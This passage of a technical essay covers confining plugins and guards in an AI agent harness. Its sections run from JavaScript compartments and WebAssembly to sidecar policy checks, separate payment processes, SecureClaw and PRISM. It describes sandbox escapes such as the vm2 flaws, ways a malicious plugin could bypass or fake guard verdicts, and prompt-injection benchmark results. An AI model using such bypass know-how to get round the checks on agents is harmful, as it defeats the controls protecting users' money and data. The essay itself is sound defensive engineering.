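Next, the harness creates a compartment, an environment with its own global object and modules. A new compartment has no network or file access, no clock and no random-number generator. Code inside it shares the frozen built-ins with the harness, so an array created on one side is still recognised as an array on the other.

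A plugin could also escape its compartment through a function the harness passes to it. In ordinary JavaScript, every function inherits a property that leads to a constructor, which compiles text into new code. That code runs with the global names of the place the function came from, so passing a plugin even one harmless function would give it access to all of the harness's global names. `lockdown` replaces the inherited constructor with one that can only raise an error, and each compartment gets its own compiler, which produces code that stays inside that compartment.

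Finally, the harness passes in the chosen capabilities. For the currency plugin, that is a rate lookup and nothing else:

```
lockdown();

const rates = new Map([["GBP", 1.2], ["USD", 0.9]]);
const rate = harden(code => rates.get(code));

const box = new Compartment({
  globals: { rate },
  __options__: true
});
harden(box.globalThis);
const convert = box.evaluate(pluginSource);

function payIn(code, recipient, amount) {
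  const euros = convert(amount, code);
  if (typeof euros !== "number") throw new Error("bad rate");
  return dispatch("pay", [recipient, euros]);
}
```

The plugin's source can now be a single line:

```
(amount, code) => amount * rate(code)
```

`harden` works like `deepFreeze` but also follows prototypes. It doesn't freeze variables hidden in a closure, so the harness can keep updating `rates` while the plugin can only look up values. The plugin never receives the recipient, so it can't redirect a payment to someone else. The type check comes before any other use of the result, for the same reason that `limit` checks the type of the amount.

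The design of `rate` matters as much as the compartment. If `rate` accepted a web address, the plugin would regain network access. If it sent any currency code to a rate server, a malicious plugin working with that server could leak payment amounts by encoding them as made-up currency codes. Having `rate` read from a table that the harness refreshes every hour avoids both problems.

According to *SES*, guest code in a bare compartment cannot modify shared built-ins, perform input or output, or measure the passage of time. This assumes that the JavaScript engine, operating system and hardware work correctly, and that any script that ran before `lockdown` behaved well. The loading order required for `limit` is therefore also required here.

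The evidence for the library is favourable but old. Three engineers spent four weeks reviewing it in June 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities, and a bug hunt with MetaMask the next month found nothing critical. The documentation still lists a further review, planned for mid-2022, as upcoming. It also mentions formal verification that found the object-capability model sound, which is stronger evidence for the model than for the thousands of lines of code that implement it.

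### LavaMoat and the plugin's own dependencies

Most plugins bring dozens of packages with them. LavaMoat uses Hardened JavaScript to put each package in its own compartment, and it reads a policy file that lists which global names and other packages each one may use. LavaMoat can generate a draft of this file from the existing code, and the developer then edits the draft.

After copying the global references it needs, LavaMoat destroys as many of the originals as it can, a step called scuttling. If the application later passes the real global object to a dependency by mistake, the dependency can use little of it. In browsers, a common security setting forbids compiling text into code at run time, so LavaMoat inserts the compartments when the developer builds the application.

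A sample policy in OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* lets one Ethereum utility package use `console.warn`, `fetch` and two other packages. This is far less access than the package would have by default, but `fetch` still lets it contact any server. A currency plugin with `fetch` could send a request to the bank, though it would still need to obtain the credential. For a payment harness, the developer would do better to replace `fetch` with a narrower function such as `rate`.

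OtterSec also warns against generating the policy while a malicious package is installed, because the generator may include the permissions the attacker needs. Runtime compartments also don't restrict scripts that run during installation. In the August 2026 attack on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, installation scripts executed the malicious payload, according to OpenTelemetry's *Supply-chain security*. The scripts used stolen credentials to spread it. Even with a strict LavaMoat policy, a harness could have had its keys stolen before the policy took effect.

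### Rewriting native code

Compartments can't confine machine code, which isn't bound by JavaScript's rules. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes how to confine machine code by changing its instructions.

Suppose the harness loads a native plugin into the block of memory from 2A000000 to 2AFFFFFF in hexadecimal. Before every write, the rewriter inserts instructions that keep the last six digits of the address and set the first two to 2A. If the plugin tries to overwrite the payment limit at 10004000, it writes to 2A004000 instead, inside its own block. The plugin may then malfunction, but the payment limit is unchanged. The rewriter adjusts jump addresses in the same way. A plugin might try to skip the inserted instructions by jumping directly to the write, so the method reserves a register for the adjusted address. That register always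 holds an address inside the block, so the write stays there even after such a jump.

Wahbe and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 4% for code with protected writes and jumps. Protecting reads as well slows the code considerably more. Without read protection, a plugin could read the bank credential, so protecting only writes and jumps is better suited to buggy plugins than to malicious ones.

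Rewriting can also enforce rules about behaviour. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, merged a security automaton, like those of self-protecting JavaScript, into a program, which then carried its own reference monitor. For example, to keep a plugin from sending anything after it reads the credential file, the rewriter inserts code that records the read and checks that record before each send. This inlined reference monitor works only if the rest of the program can't jump past the checks or alter the recorded state. Fault isolation can provide that protection for machine code, and the language's type rules can provide it for Java programs.

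### WebAssembly and its import list

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that languages such as C and Rust can compile to. A WebAssembly module reads and writes its own block of memory, and the runtime confines every access to that block. The format has no instruction for opening a file or a connection. The module has to import a function for that, and the host decides whether to supply one. The currency plugin in WebAssembly's text form looks like this:

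```
(module
  (import "harness" "rate"
    (func $rate (param i32) (result f64)))
  (func (export "convert")
    (param $amount f64) (param $code i32) (result f64)
    local.get $amount
    local.get $code
    call $rate
    f64.mul))
```

The harness can read a module's import list before running it and refuse the module if it imports anything other than `rate`. Nobody can reliably get such a list from the source code of a JavaScript or Python plugin.

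Some agent runtimes now use WebAssembly to confine tools. Wassette, which Microsoft released in 2025, runs WebAssembly components as tools for agents and gives them no access to files, network addresses or environment variables until someone grants it. Some of Wassette's built-in tools can grant permissions, so a harness should ask the user before letting the model call them. IronClaw, a 2026 agent runtime in the style of OpenClaw, lets a WebAssembly tool make web requests, use secrets or call other tools only with explicit permission. It limits web requests to approved addresses and adds the credentials outside the tool's memory.

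These runtimes expose far less than OpenClaw does to its native plugins, but someone still has to choose which permissions to grant. A tool that is allowed to contact the bank's address and have a credential attached can make payments, so `limit` has to be in the function that performs the request.

### Memory protection keys

Some processors can divide a process's memory without requiring its code to be rewritten. On recent x86 chips, the operating system can tag each page of memory with one of 16 protection keys, and a register controls which keys' pages the running code may read or write. A program can change that register without calling the kernel, so changing access is fast. A native library could keep the bank credential on pages with their own key, allow access just before signing a request, and block it afterwards.

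However, any code in the process, including the plugin, can change the register. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by searching the program's executable memory for byte sequences that change the register, and allowing them only where a safe entry or exit sequence follows. The paper reports a measured overhead below 1% at 100,000 switches per second. A payment tool would switch only a few times per payment, so speed is no reason to reject this approach.

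In *PKU Pitfalls*, Connor, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) then attacked ERIM and a similar system, Hodor. They went through the kernel, which does not distinguish between parts of a process, rather than attacking the hardware. Some kernel interfaces read or write a process's memory on request without checking the register, and others let code change the memory layout or restore saved register values. These interfaces break the guarantee that every access to the protected pages respects the key. To restore that guarantee, the system must also check the relevant kernel calls, which adds overhead and requires maintaining a list of those calls.

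Keys also fit poorly with most harnesses. A JavaScript engine keeps the guard's and the plugin's objects in the same heap, often on the same pages. It also constantly generates new machine code, which ERIM would have to search. Keys could protect a small native library that holds the credential, but probably not `limit` as written here.

| Mechanism | Code it confines | Can the plugin read the bank credential in memory? | Can it open its own connection? |
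|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened JavaScript compartment | JavaScript | Only through an object it receives | Only through an object it receives |
| Fault isolation for writes and jumps | Rewritten machine code | Yes | Only if the rewriter leaves system calls in place |
| WebAssembly | Modules compiled to it | Only if the host passes it in | Only through an import |
| Protection keys | Machine code | Not if the system also checks kernel calls | Yes |

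### Java's Security Manager

Java tried to confine plugins from its first release. Its Security Manager denied file and network access to applets, which were small programs that a browser downloaded, but allowed it for local code. Java had only eight packages of standard classes then, so it was feasible to add the checks. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a later redesign treated all code as untrusted by default and let users grant individual permissions.

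Before allowing an operation, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code that had led to it. If the currency plugin asked a library to download a rate, the plugin needed network permission too, not just the library, unless the library's author had used a special, difficult interface. To limit file reading to one folder, developers had to list every other permission the application needed. Many gave up and granted all permissions. Java left the mechanism off by default because the checks were slow.

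*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) permanently disabled Java's Security Manager in version 24 of the Java Development Kit. By then, more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges temporarily, for example to read an internal time-zone file. Reviewers had to consider both requirements in every change, though hardly anyone used the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley advise developers to confine Java programs with containers, hypervisors and operating-system controls, as they would any other program.

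These reasons are mostly about burden and disuse, so the case supports the claim that language-level confinement can't work less strongly than people sometimes think. It is good evidence that developers won't write fine-grained permissions by hand. The removal was careful. A program set to enable the Security Manager at start-up now fails to start, so nobody runs unprotected without noticing.

### Python's restricted modes

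Early versions of Python had a restricted mode, which Python 2.3 disabled because the developers couldn't readily fix its known holes. Stinner later spent three years on another attempt, pysandbox, and concluded in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013) that it was "broken by design". Other developers had said so earlier, but Stinner was convinced only after working on it.

Pysandbox had become unusable as well as unsafe. In a message that Nelson (2013) quoted in the same thread, Stinner explained that the protections blocked basic operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary. The sandbox also couldn't wrap arbitrary objects, so a host had no way to pass one in. It was good for little more than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. A plugin system needs a safe way to hand over a capability, which pysandbox lacked.

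In the same discussion, Coghlan (2013) trusted only platform-level mechanisms such as SELinux and Linux containers, and even those only slightly. Even Lua, a much smaller language, was hard to secure inside a process.

A participant in a 2016 thread, *Challenge*, disagreed and defended another attempt, arguing that the sandbox in PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, wouldn't exist if its developers had believed the conventional wisdom. But as Coghlan (2014) explained in *Reviving restricted mode?*, PyPy's sandbox sends all system access through a host application in a separate process. The example therefore supports sandboxing Python, but hardly supports doing so within a single process.

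### vm2 and the leaks between two worlds

The built-in Node.js module `node:vm` runs code with a different global object. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module is "not a security mechanism" and should not be used to run untrusted code. Developers have often mistaken it for a compartment, which it resembles.

The open-source library vm2 builds a sandbox on top of that module by placing proxies between the untrusted code and the host, much like a membrane. In July 2023 its maintainer, Patrik Simek, discontinued it after a series of escapes. He wrote of "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible" and recommended another library, isolated-vm. He revived vm2 in late 2025.

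The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a later escape, from January, that involved promises, the objects that represent unfinished work. vm2 had secured its own version of promises, but JavaScript's `async` functions create the engine's version, which vm2 hadn't secured properly. The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists a dozen more critical flaws from May, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10.0. One bypassed the fix for a 2023 flaw, and three were still present in version 3.11.0, which fixed most of the others.

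One of the twelve would have defeated `limit` without running a system command. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, vm2 gave code in the sandbox proxies for the host's real built-in objects, and changes to the proxies also changed those objects. A plugin in the sandbox could therefore have replaced the list search function that the guard outside the sandbox used.

A later flaw came from configuration. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* reports that the first example in vm2's instructions allowed external modules to be loaded from the project's folder. That folder normally contains the installed packages, and vm2 loaded such modules with the host's full powers by default. Version 3.11.7 blocks the attack GitLab found, but developers still have to restrict the allowed folder and change the default themselves.

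The vm2 project's own documentation now says to expect further escapes and tells people who run code from completely untrusted sources to use something stronger. It still lists plugins by vetted authors among the suitable uses, provided the developer adds other layers of protection. It recommends isolated-vm as a more robust alternative, which keeps untrusted code in a separate heap within the same process. However, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and needs manual updates of its JavaScript engine.

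### The capability researchers' reply

People usually cite Java, Python and vm2 as evidence that sandboxes inside a process fail. Capability researchers reply that these systems share a design mistake: they start with code that can do everything and then try to remove its powers. An attacker needs only one route that the sandbox's author missed. In a compartment, guest code starts with no powers, and the host grants it a few.

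The details of the escapes support this. vm2 maintains two sets of built-in objects with a complicated border between them, and several of the 2026 flaws let an object cross that border unprotected. Hardened JavaScript has one frozen set, so a plugin that reaches a shared built-in cannot change it. Java's redesign nominally started code with no permissions, but a new library method was restricted only if its author remembered to add a check. In a capability system, a plugin cannot call a method it has no reference to, so that method needs no check.

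The reply works better for WebAssembly than for JavaScript, because only JavaScript code started with ambient authority. `lockdown` therefore also has to remove that authority, and it depends on the engine having no unexpected feature that exposes a changeable object. Node.js had one in an old module called `domain`, and *SES* will not run alongside that module. A future engine could have another. Still, the removal happens once, in one library that specialists review, which is considerably better than relying on many scattered checks.

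The argument offers little practical help for Python. Python has no equivalent of `lockdown`, and its introspection lets code obtain references that nobody passed to it. A Python harness can confine a plugin by running it as WebAssembly or in a separate process.

### What a confined plugin can still do

A plugin in a compartment can loop forever. JavaScript harnesses usually run everything on one thread, so the loop also stops `limit`, the approval screen and any timer meant to end the plugin. *SES* lists endless execution and unlimited memory use among the things it doesn't prevent. vm2's time limit covers only code that runs synchronously through one of its methods. A program of about 100 bytes in vm2 can also make the host allocate more than 100 megabytes unless the developer sets a cap. Many WebAssembly runtimes handle this better because they can count instructions and limit each module's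 memory.

A plugin can also crash the host. In vm2, certain failures in the plugin's asynchronous code reach the host as unhandled errors, which by default end the whole Node.js process. If this happens while the harness is splitting a restaurant bill four ways, the payments stop, but two of the shares may already have been paid.

Code with a precise clock can time operations and sometimes infer secrets held in memory it can't read, because processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. This is one reason compartments have no clock. If a guest needs a precise timer, the library's documentation advises the host to put only that guest in the process. A host can also provide a clock by accident, because two programs that share a certain kind of memory buffer can build one from it.

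Frozen objects and compartments can't stop code that writes to memory directly, so bugs in the native code beneath JavaScript can undo the confinement. Akamai's *Inside Node2Shell* describes a 2026 flaw in the native code that Node.js uses to decompress data. A malicious server could corrupt the process's memory by sending a malformed response to the built-in `fetch` function, and could possibly run its own code there. A confined plugin couldn't send that response, but the harness could receive it during its hourly request for exchange rates.

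The remaining danger is that a plugin can misuse the power it was given, without exploiting any flaw. Suppose the currency plugin converts 40 pounds to euros. The correct result is 48, but if the plugin returns 100, `limit` allows the payment and Ada receives 52 euros too much. The harness could check the result by doing the conversion itself, but then it wouldn't need the plugin. A simpler check is to show the owner both amounts before paying.

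## Moving the check and the credentials to another process

Confining plugins takes separate work for each language, and in Python it barely works. A developer can instead leave the plugins in the harness and move the payment limit and the bank credential into a second process. How much protection this gives depends on which parts the developer moves.

### What a process boundary gives

The operating system normally stops one process from reading or writing another's memory. If `limit` runs in a second process, the currency plugin can't follow a reference to the number 100, and replacing the list search inside the harness doesn't affect the one that `limit` uses. The plugin can only send messages through a channel such as a socket, and a message is plain data. An object that would return 90 to the guard and 8,000 to the bank's library becomes fixed text when the plugin sends it, and the second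 process parses that text once.

However, the kernel grants many permissions by user account. Two processes running under the same account can usually read each other's files and stop each other, and on some systems one can attach a debugger to the other and read its memory. The second process therefore needs its own account, container or machine.

The receiving process also can't identify which part of the harness sent a message. The kernel can identify only the process at the other end of a local socket, and the dispatcher and the currency plugin run in the same process.

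### DefenseClaw protects the verdict

DefenseClaw, Cisco's security software for agents, adds a plugin to OpenClaw and runs a second process called a sidecar. According to Cisco's *OpenClaw Plugin*, the plugin registers a `before_tool_call` hook that sends each tool's name and arguments to the sidecar. The sidecar replies with allow, warn or block, and the plugin blocks the call if necessary. Cisco's *Architecture* states that "all decision logic is in the sidecar", so there is only one place to audit and to update when the policy changes.

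Moving only the check to a sidecar takes the decision point out of the harness but leaves the enforcement point inside. Suppose the sidecar holds the 100-euro rule while `pay` and its credential stay in the harness. The sidecar denies a payment of 8,000 euros, but code in the harness has to act on that denial. If a malicious plugin has changed that code to ignore denials, the bank makes the payment while the sidecar's log shows it as blocked. If the plugin calls `pay` directly, the sidecar never receives a request, so its log has no record of the payment.

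Moving the decision doesn't fix the cents example either, because the hook would still send the sidecar the original 80.

DefenseClaw also inspects traffic to the model. ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security* explains that the plugin replaces the process's shared functions for web requests so calls to the model go through DefenseClaw's proxy. Other plugins in the process can replace the same functions. The plugin sends the model provider's credential with each request, so the harness still holds that credential and could use it without the proxy.

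The default settings favour availability. The plugin's default mode is "observe", which logs verdicts without blocking anything. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, if a hook can't reach the sidecar, or gets an answer it can't use, the tool runs and the operator gets a warning. Cisco argues that restarting a sidecar shouldn't stop a developer's work. Two separate settings reverse these defaults, and Cisco recommends using both only in regulated deployments with several tenants, where someone should be on call for sidecar failures. The defaults make sense for a gradual rollout, and Cisco's *OpenClaw* suggests observing for at least a week before enforcing, but an owner who relies on the payment limit would have to change them.

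### Giving the payment key to another process

No code in the harness has to obey the verdict if the second process makes the payment itself. The harness keeps a `pay` function that only sends a request:

```
function pay(id, recipient, amount):
    return payment_process.send(id, recipient, amount)
```

The payment process runs under its own account, and only that account can read the bank key:

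```
key = read_secret("bank-key")

function handle(message):
    id, recipient, amount = parse(message)
    if not (0 < amount <= 100): return Denied
    if recipient not in payees: return Denied
    if not ids.claim(id): return AlreadyHandled
    return bank.transfer(key, recipient, amount)
```

A plugin can no longer bypass the check by avoiding a hook in the harness. It can unwrap `pay`, replace the entry in the tool table or call the function from its own code, but the request still arrives at `handle`. It can open a connection to the bank, but it has no key. If the currency plugin changes 80 to 8,000, the payment process receives 8,000 and denies the payment, because it checks the same values it sends to the bank.

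`ids.claim` writes the identifier to disk and fails if it is already there, so a retry that reuses the identifier after a timeout doesn't pay Ada twice. If the process crashes between the claim and the transfer, a person has to find out whether the bank paid.

When moving the key, the owner should also ask the bank for a new one, because copies of the old key may remain in configuration files, environment variables or logs that the harness can read.

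A malicious plugin can still request 90 euros for Ada, and the payment process will pay. The process can limit the damage by keeping a daily total, which `limit` couldn't do reliably in memory that plugins share. The approval screen also has to move out of the harness, because a plugin there could answer in the owner's place.

Some designs for managing cloud infrastructure use the same division. InfoQ describes a gateway with separate components for validating an agent's intent, deciding on it and executing it, so the agent neither holds credentials nor calls infrastructure interfaces. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), the model proposes a structured action, such as shutting down a server, and gives a reason for it. Only the control plane, which manages the infrastructure, holds credentials for changing it. After approving an action, the control plane issues a short-lived token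 for that action alone.

He and Yu tested a prototype with 7,500 acceptable and 2,500 unsafe proposals for simulated cloud operations. Policy rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe ones. A consistency check rejected the other 175, which followed the rules but gave reasons that contradicted the measurements, such as claiming that a server was overheating when its temperature was normal. This check would be less effective against an attacker who gives a true reason for a harmful action. He and Yu say their guarantees don't hold if there is any other way to execute an action.

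Short-lived tokens address a problem with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the policy engine that runs inside the agent's process. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next. The toolkit neither tracks nor revokes the token, so an attacker who compromises the agent during the second task can send email.

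### SecureClaw

The payment process protects the key but not the data the harness reads. If the assistant opens an invoice, every plugin in the harness's process may be able to read it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) treats unauthorised actions and exposed data as two problems that need separate controls. It assumes that an attacker may control the entire agent runtime, which covers malicious plugins as well as injected text.

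A trusted gateway handles reads. When the agent opens an invoice, the gateway keeps the document in a protected store and returns a reference such as `INV_42` and a short summary like "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The model can plan with the summary and pass the reference to other tools, but it can't use the reference to retrieve the document. Each reference is tied to a caller, a session, an expiry time, a document version and a set of permitted destinations.

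Actions go through a protocol called PREVIEW–COMMIT. Suppose the agent wants to send the invoice to an approver.

1. The runtime proposes the action and its inputs.
2. The gateway adds the authenticated caller, the session and other relevant context, and writes the complete request ρ in a fixed format, Canon(ρ).
3. The gateway computes a keyed checksum, *h* = HMAC(*k*, Canon(ρ)), where the runtime doesn't know the key *k*.
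4. The policy engine decides on the request and authenticates a verdict that names *h*.
5. The executor, the only component that can call the email service, recomputes *h* from the request it received. It also checks that the approval is recent, that nobody has used it before and that the user has confirmed if necessary.
6. If every check succeeds, the executor replaces the reference with the invoice and sends it. Otherwise it does nothing.

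If the runtime changes the recipient after step 4, the executor computes a different checksum and rejects the request. Ma and Schmid prove a bound on the attacker's chance of getting the executor to accept a request that nobody authorised, one that differs from the authorised request, or the same request twice:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Adv(MAC) + ε

Adv(MAC) is the chance of forging the authentication code on a verdict, and ε is the chance that two different requests have the same checksum. Both are negligible with standard cryptography, so security depends mostly on the proof's assumptions. Every external action must go through the executor, and the fixed format must include every field that affects the result. If the format left out a payment's currency, an approval for 90 euros would also be valid for 90 pounds.

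#### Benchmark results

Ma and Schmid ran three benchmarks, mainly with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. AgentDojo plants instructions in the content an agent reads in settings such as banking and travel. AgentLeak tests whether private data leaks into final answers, messages between agents or shared memory. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests five styles of direct prompt injection. Of the other defences in the table, IPIGuard and DRIFT work inside the runtime, while Faramesh authorises actions as the agent requests them.

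| System | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentLeak attack scenarios with a leak | ASB attacks that succeeded | ASB tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48% | 70.10% | 93.95% | 91.65% | 0.85% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% | 64.95% | 78.63% | 99.60% | 22.05% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% | 59.79% | 72.18% | 87.75% | 0.45% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 60.82% | 93.95% | 0% | 3.70% |
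| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 60.82% | 3.23% | 0% | 88.90% |

Faramesh stopped every ASB attack, but on AgentLeak private data leaked as often as it did with no defence, because blocking an action doesn't remove data the runtime has already read. In a small test with 24 attacks per setting, removing SecureClaw's references led to five leaks through messages between agents, while removing the executor's check but keeping the references led to none.

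SecureClaw completed about nine percentage points fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks than the undefended agent. It let through 4 of the 629 AgentDojo attacks. Another system, CaMeL, stopped them all but completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks. Much of SecureClaw's success under attack comes from its denial messages, which suggest a safe next step, such as saving a draft. In a sample of 50 ASB cases, these messages raised task completion from 70% to 86%. On four other models, SecureClaw again let through none of the 2,000 ASB attacks.

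The policy allowed the actions used in the four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded. In three, the policy didn't restrict the action tightly enough to the right recipient or context, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong object. Of the 16 AgentLeak scenarios with a leak, 15 leaked through the agent's final answer.

#### Attacks on the executor

Tests that attack the executor directly are more informative about malicious plugins than prompt injection tests. Ma and Schmid wrote 25 attack scenarios and four legitimate requests. The attacks included forged verdicts, altered recipients, expired approvals and requests from other sessions. The executor denied all the attacks and accepted all the legitimate requests. In a payment example, it stopped an attacker from raising the amount from $100 to $10,000, redirecting the money, forging an approval or replaying an earlier payment. All four of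 these attacks worked when the executor's check was off.

These tests show that the executor validates what it receives. Ma and Schmid only assume that a real deployment has no other route to the bank. A company that leaves an old email credential in the harness would still pass all 29 scenarios.

The read side depends on labelling private data correctly. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss 1% of protected fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attack scenarios. When it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. A detector that didn't look at the values found 99.22% of the protected fields, but it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. Marking too much is safer, and a cautious version that used only the data's schema had no such leaks and completed 85.9% of tasks.

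The summaries also release some private data by design, including up to 512 characters of each text field. A plugin in the runtime could therefore read the start of most emails, though the summaries replace account numbers and addresses with tokens. Ma and Schmid compared the summaries of 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one private detail, and the summaries showed the difference in 35 pairs.

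### PRISM, which leaves the runtime as it is

SecureClaw requires developers to reroute sensitive reads and external actions. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a system that attaches to OpenClaw without changing its code. A plugin of about 980 lines runs in the OpenClaw process and uses ten hooks covering incoming messages, prompts, tool calls, tool results, outgoing messages and the start of sub-agents. The plugin scores text for signs of injection and adds up the risk over a session. As the total rises, it first warns the model, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally blocks new sub-agents.

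Four sidecars are optional. One scans suspicious tool results with a local language model, another applies policy to the tool calls that operators route through it, a third provides a dashboard, and the fourth watches important files for changes. If the scanner fails, the plugin raises the risk score but doesn't block the call.

Li tested different parts of the system on 80 handwritten cases, 44 of them attacks. The plugin alone blocked 20 attacks, the plugin with the scanner blocked 24, and the full system blocked 42. The last increase is partly an effect of the test design, which weakens it as evidence for moving checks out of the process. The 18 additional attacks match the 18 cases that test tool policy, which only the full configuration could check. The full system also blocked 5 of the 36 harmless cases.

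None of this measures resistance to a malicious plugin, because Li assumes the OpenClaw process is intact. Li concedes that new forms of injection may get past both detectors, that the path checks don't follow symbolic links, and that the audit log makes tampering visible but can't prevent it. PRISM doesn't replace an operating-system sandbox, and Li calls the results preliminary. An owner who mainly worries about injected text can install PRISM with much less work than SecureClaw requires. But if the bank key stays in the OpenClaw process, PRISM does little to stop a plugin from using the key directly.

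### What the extra process costs

The published timings cover different steps, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.

| Design | Measured step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit in one process | Policy evaluation | Under 0.1 ms |
| Agent Governance Toolkit, distributed | Network round trip | 1–10 ms |
| Agent Governance Toolkit, distributed | One governed interaction between agents | 5–50 ms |
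| He and Yu's prototype | From proposal to log entry, median | 12.4 ms |
| SecureClaw with one policy service | Policy check, average | 15.4 ms |
| SecureClaw with two policy evaluators | Policy check, average | 148.6 ms |
| PRISM with all components | Complete test case, 95th percentile | 15.8 s |

Microsoft's fastest figure applies when the guard and the agent share a process. Microsoft's *Architecture* states, "The enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter". The separate containers Microsoft recommends don't change this, because the governance middleware runs inside the agent's container. In a distributed deployment, checking signatures adds to network time, and first contact between two agents takes 10 to 50 ms.

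PRISM's slowest cases come from the local language model, not from crossing a process boundary. The full system's median time was 1.8 ms. SecureClaw was timed on a single workstation, mostly on policy checks that didn't end in an action, so a deployment across several machines would take longer.

Ma and Schmid put a typical model response at 500 to 2,000 ms, so another 15 ms hardly matters for a payment. It matters more when an agent makes 1,000 file reads one after another, because checking them would add 15 seconds.

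### Lost context and signed statements

A separate process may lack information that the harness has. agentgateway (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a configuration file, gets credentials from a database and then contacts an outside server. A policy might allow each step on its own, even though the sequence is an attack.

Running the check inside the harness doesn't solve this by itself. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit doesn't connect such steps, so an agent that is allowed to read a customer list and post to a chat service can post the list there. The toolkit's engine can also run as a sidecar, which Microsoft says keeps no state because each request carries its own context. This makes the sidecar easy to deploy, but a malicious plugin that writes the request can leave out the earlier steps.

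The harness could sign the context, but this helps only if plugins can't use the signing key. OpenClaw gives each tool hook information about who started the current run, including whether the sender is the owner, and OpenClaw's *Building plugins* warns developers to treat missing fields as unproven. This information is useful within OpenClaw, but if OpenClaw signed it and sent it to the payment process, the signature would prove only that some code with access to OpenClaw's key had signed it. The same caution applies to the identifier that DefenseClaw uses to link a tool call to its prompt, because the plugin generates that identifier, according to Cisco's *OpenClaw integration*.

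The signature therefore has to come from outside the harness. Suppose the owner uses a separate chat app that signs a statement for each payment request:

```
statement = {
  user: "owner", recipient: "Ada", max: 40,
  expires: "10:05", id: "7f3a"
}
signature = sign(chat_app_key, statement)
```

The payment process checks the signature and pays only what the statement covers. A plugin can no longer obtain 90 euros for Ada, because it can't produce a statement for that amount, and it can't reuse the old one. The payment process can use the signed context to check who made the request, what it was for, and whether it is still current.

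A signature doesn't show whether the model understood the request. If the owner writes "pay Ada what I owe her" and the model turns these words into 40 euros, an email with false instructions could influence the amount, so the owner should see and confirm the number in the chat app before the app signs. Signatures also don't show the sequence in agentgateway's example unless a trusted component, like SecureClaw's gateway, handled and recorded the earlier reads.

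### Coarse arguments

A gateway can check only the request it receives, and a shell command or a block of free text is as hard to interpret in a second process as in the harness. Signing the request doesn't help, because it stays just as vague. SecureClaw's remaining AgentDojo failures involve requests like these, and Ma and Schmid suggest policies that tie each permission to a particular recipient, object and stage of the task.

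If the payment process can look up records itself, it can check a request without relying on what the runtime reports. For example, given a reference to an invoice, it can compare the requested amount and account with those on the stored document.

The separate process should also identify an action by its effect. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that registering a tool under an unexpected name can avoid rules based on tool names. If the process checks every use of the bank key, renaming the `pay` tool doesn't avoid the check.

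### Upkeep and outages

A second process needs updates, monitoring and a plan for when it fails. SecureClaw also needs an inventory of every interface that can act on the outside world, and somebody has to label the private fields in every data source. With signed context, the operator also has to issue and replace signing keys.

Outages have a simpler result when the second process holds the credential. In DefenseClaw, the harness can still run tools while the sidecar is down, so the operator must choose whether to allow it. If the payment process is down, nobody can pay, whatever the settings, so Ada has to wait for her money.

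### The gateway as a target

Collecting credentials in one place makes that place more attractive to attackers. Ma and Schmid state that if an attacker takes over the executor, control over actions fails completely, and the attacker may also read the private data the executor needs. A compromised gateway can disclose the data it handles and change requests before the policy engine receives them. The optional version with two policy evaluators reveals less of each request to either one, but it doesn't protect authorisation if one of them is malicious.

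Signed context doesn't help much against this, because a compromised payment process can skip the signature check. It would help if the bank itself verified the owner's approval, since the attacker would then need more than the payment key.

Otherwise the remedy is to keep each process small and its powers narrow. The payment process needs no plugins, language model or general shell, so its code can be short enough for people to review, as Anderson required. The email credential can go to a different process under a different user account. The owner can also keep only a few hundred euros in the account the key can reach, which caps the loss even if an attacker takes over the payment process.

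## Enforcement in the operating-system kernel and measured coverage

Even after the bank key is moved into a payment process, the currency plugin can still read the owner's files, start programs and send what it finds to any server. Each of these actions goes through the kernel, so a check there can block it even if the plugin has disabled every guard in the harness. But the kernel receives little information about an action's purpose, and in one recent test a kernel-level control missed 8 of 15 actions.

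### From function calls to system calls

When a plugin calls `fetch`, JavaScript code prepares the request, and native code in Node.js then makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel. `socket` creates an endpoint, `connect` opens a connection to an address, and `write` or `sendmsg` sends data. A plugin that replaces `fetch` or brings its own network library still has to make such calls. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, checks system calls because agents depend on this interface and it rarely changes. However, a simple permission, such as reading files, corresponds to several system calls, and a policy that omits one of them has a gap.

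Seccomp, a Linux system-call filter, examines each call as it enters the kernel. It can compare numbers but can't follow a pointer into the program's memory. Because `connect` passes its destination through a pointer, seccomp alone can forbid all connections but can't allow just one destination. Linux security modules use hooks further inside the kernel, which run just before it opens a particular file or connects a particular socket. A module can block the operation by returning an error from the hook. One such module, Landlock, lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself.

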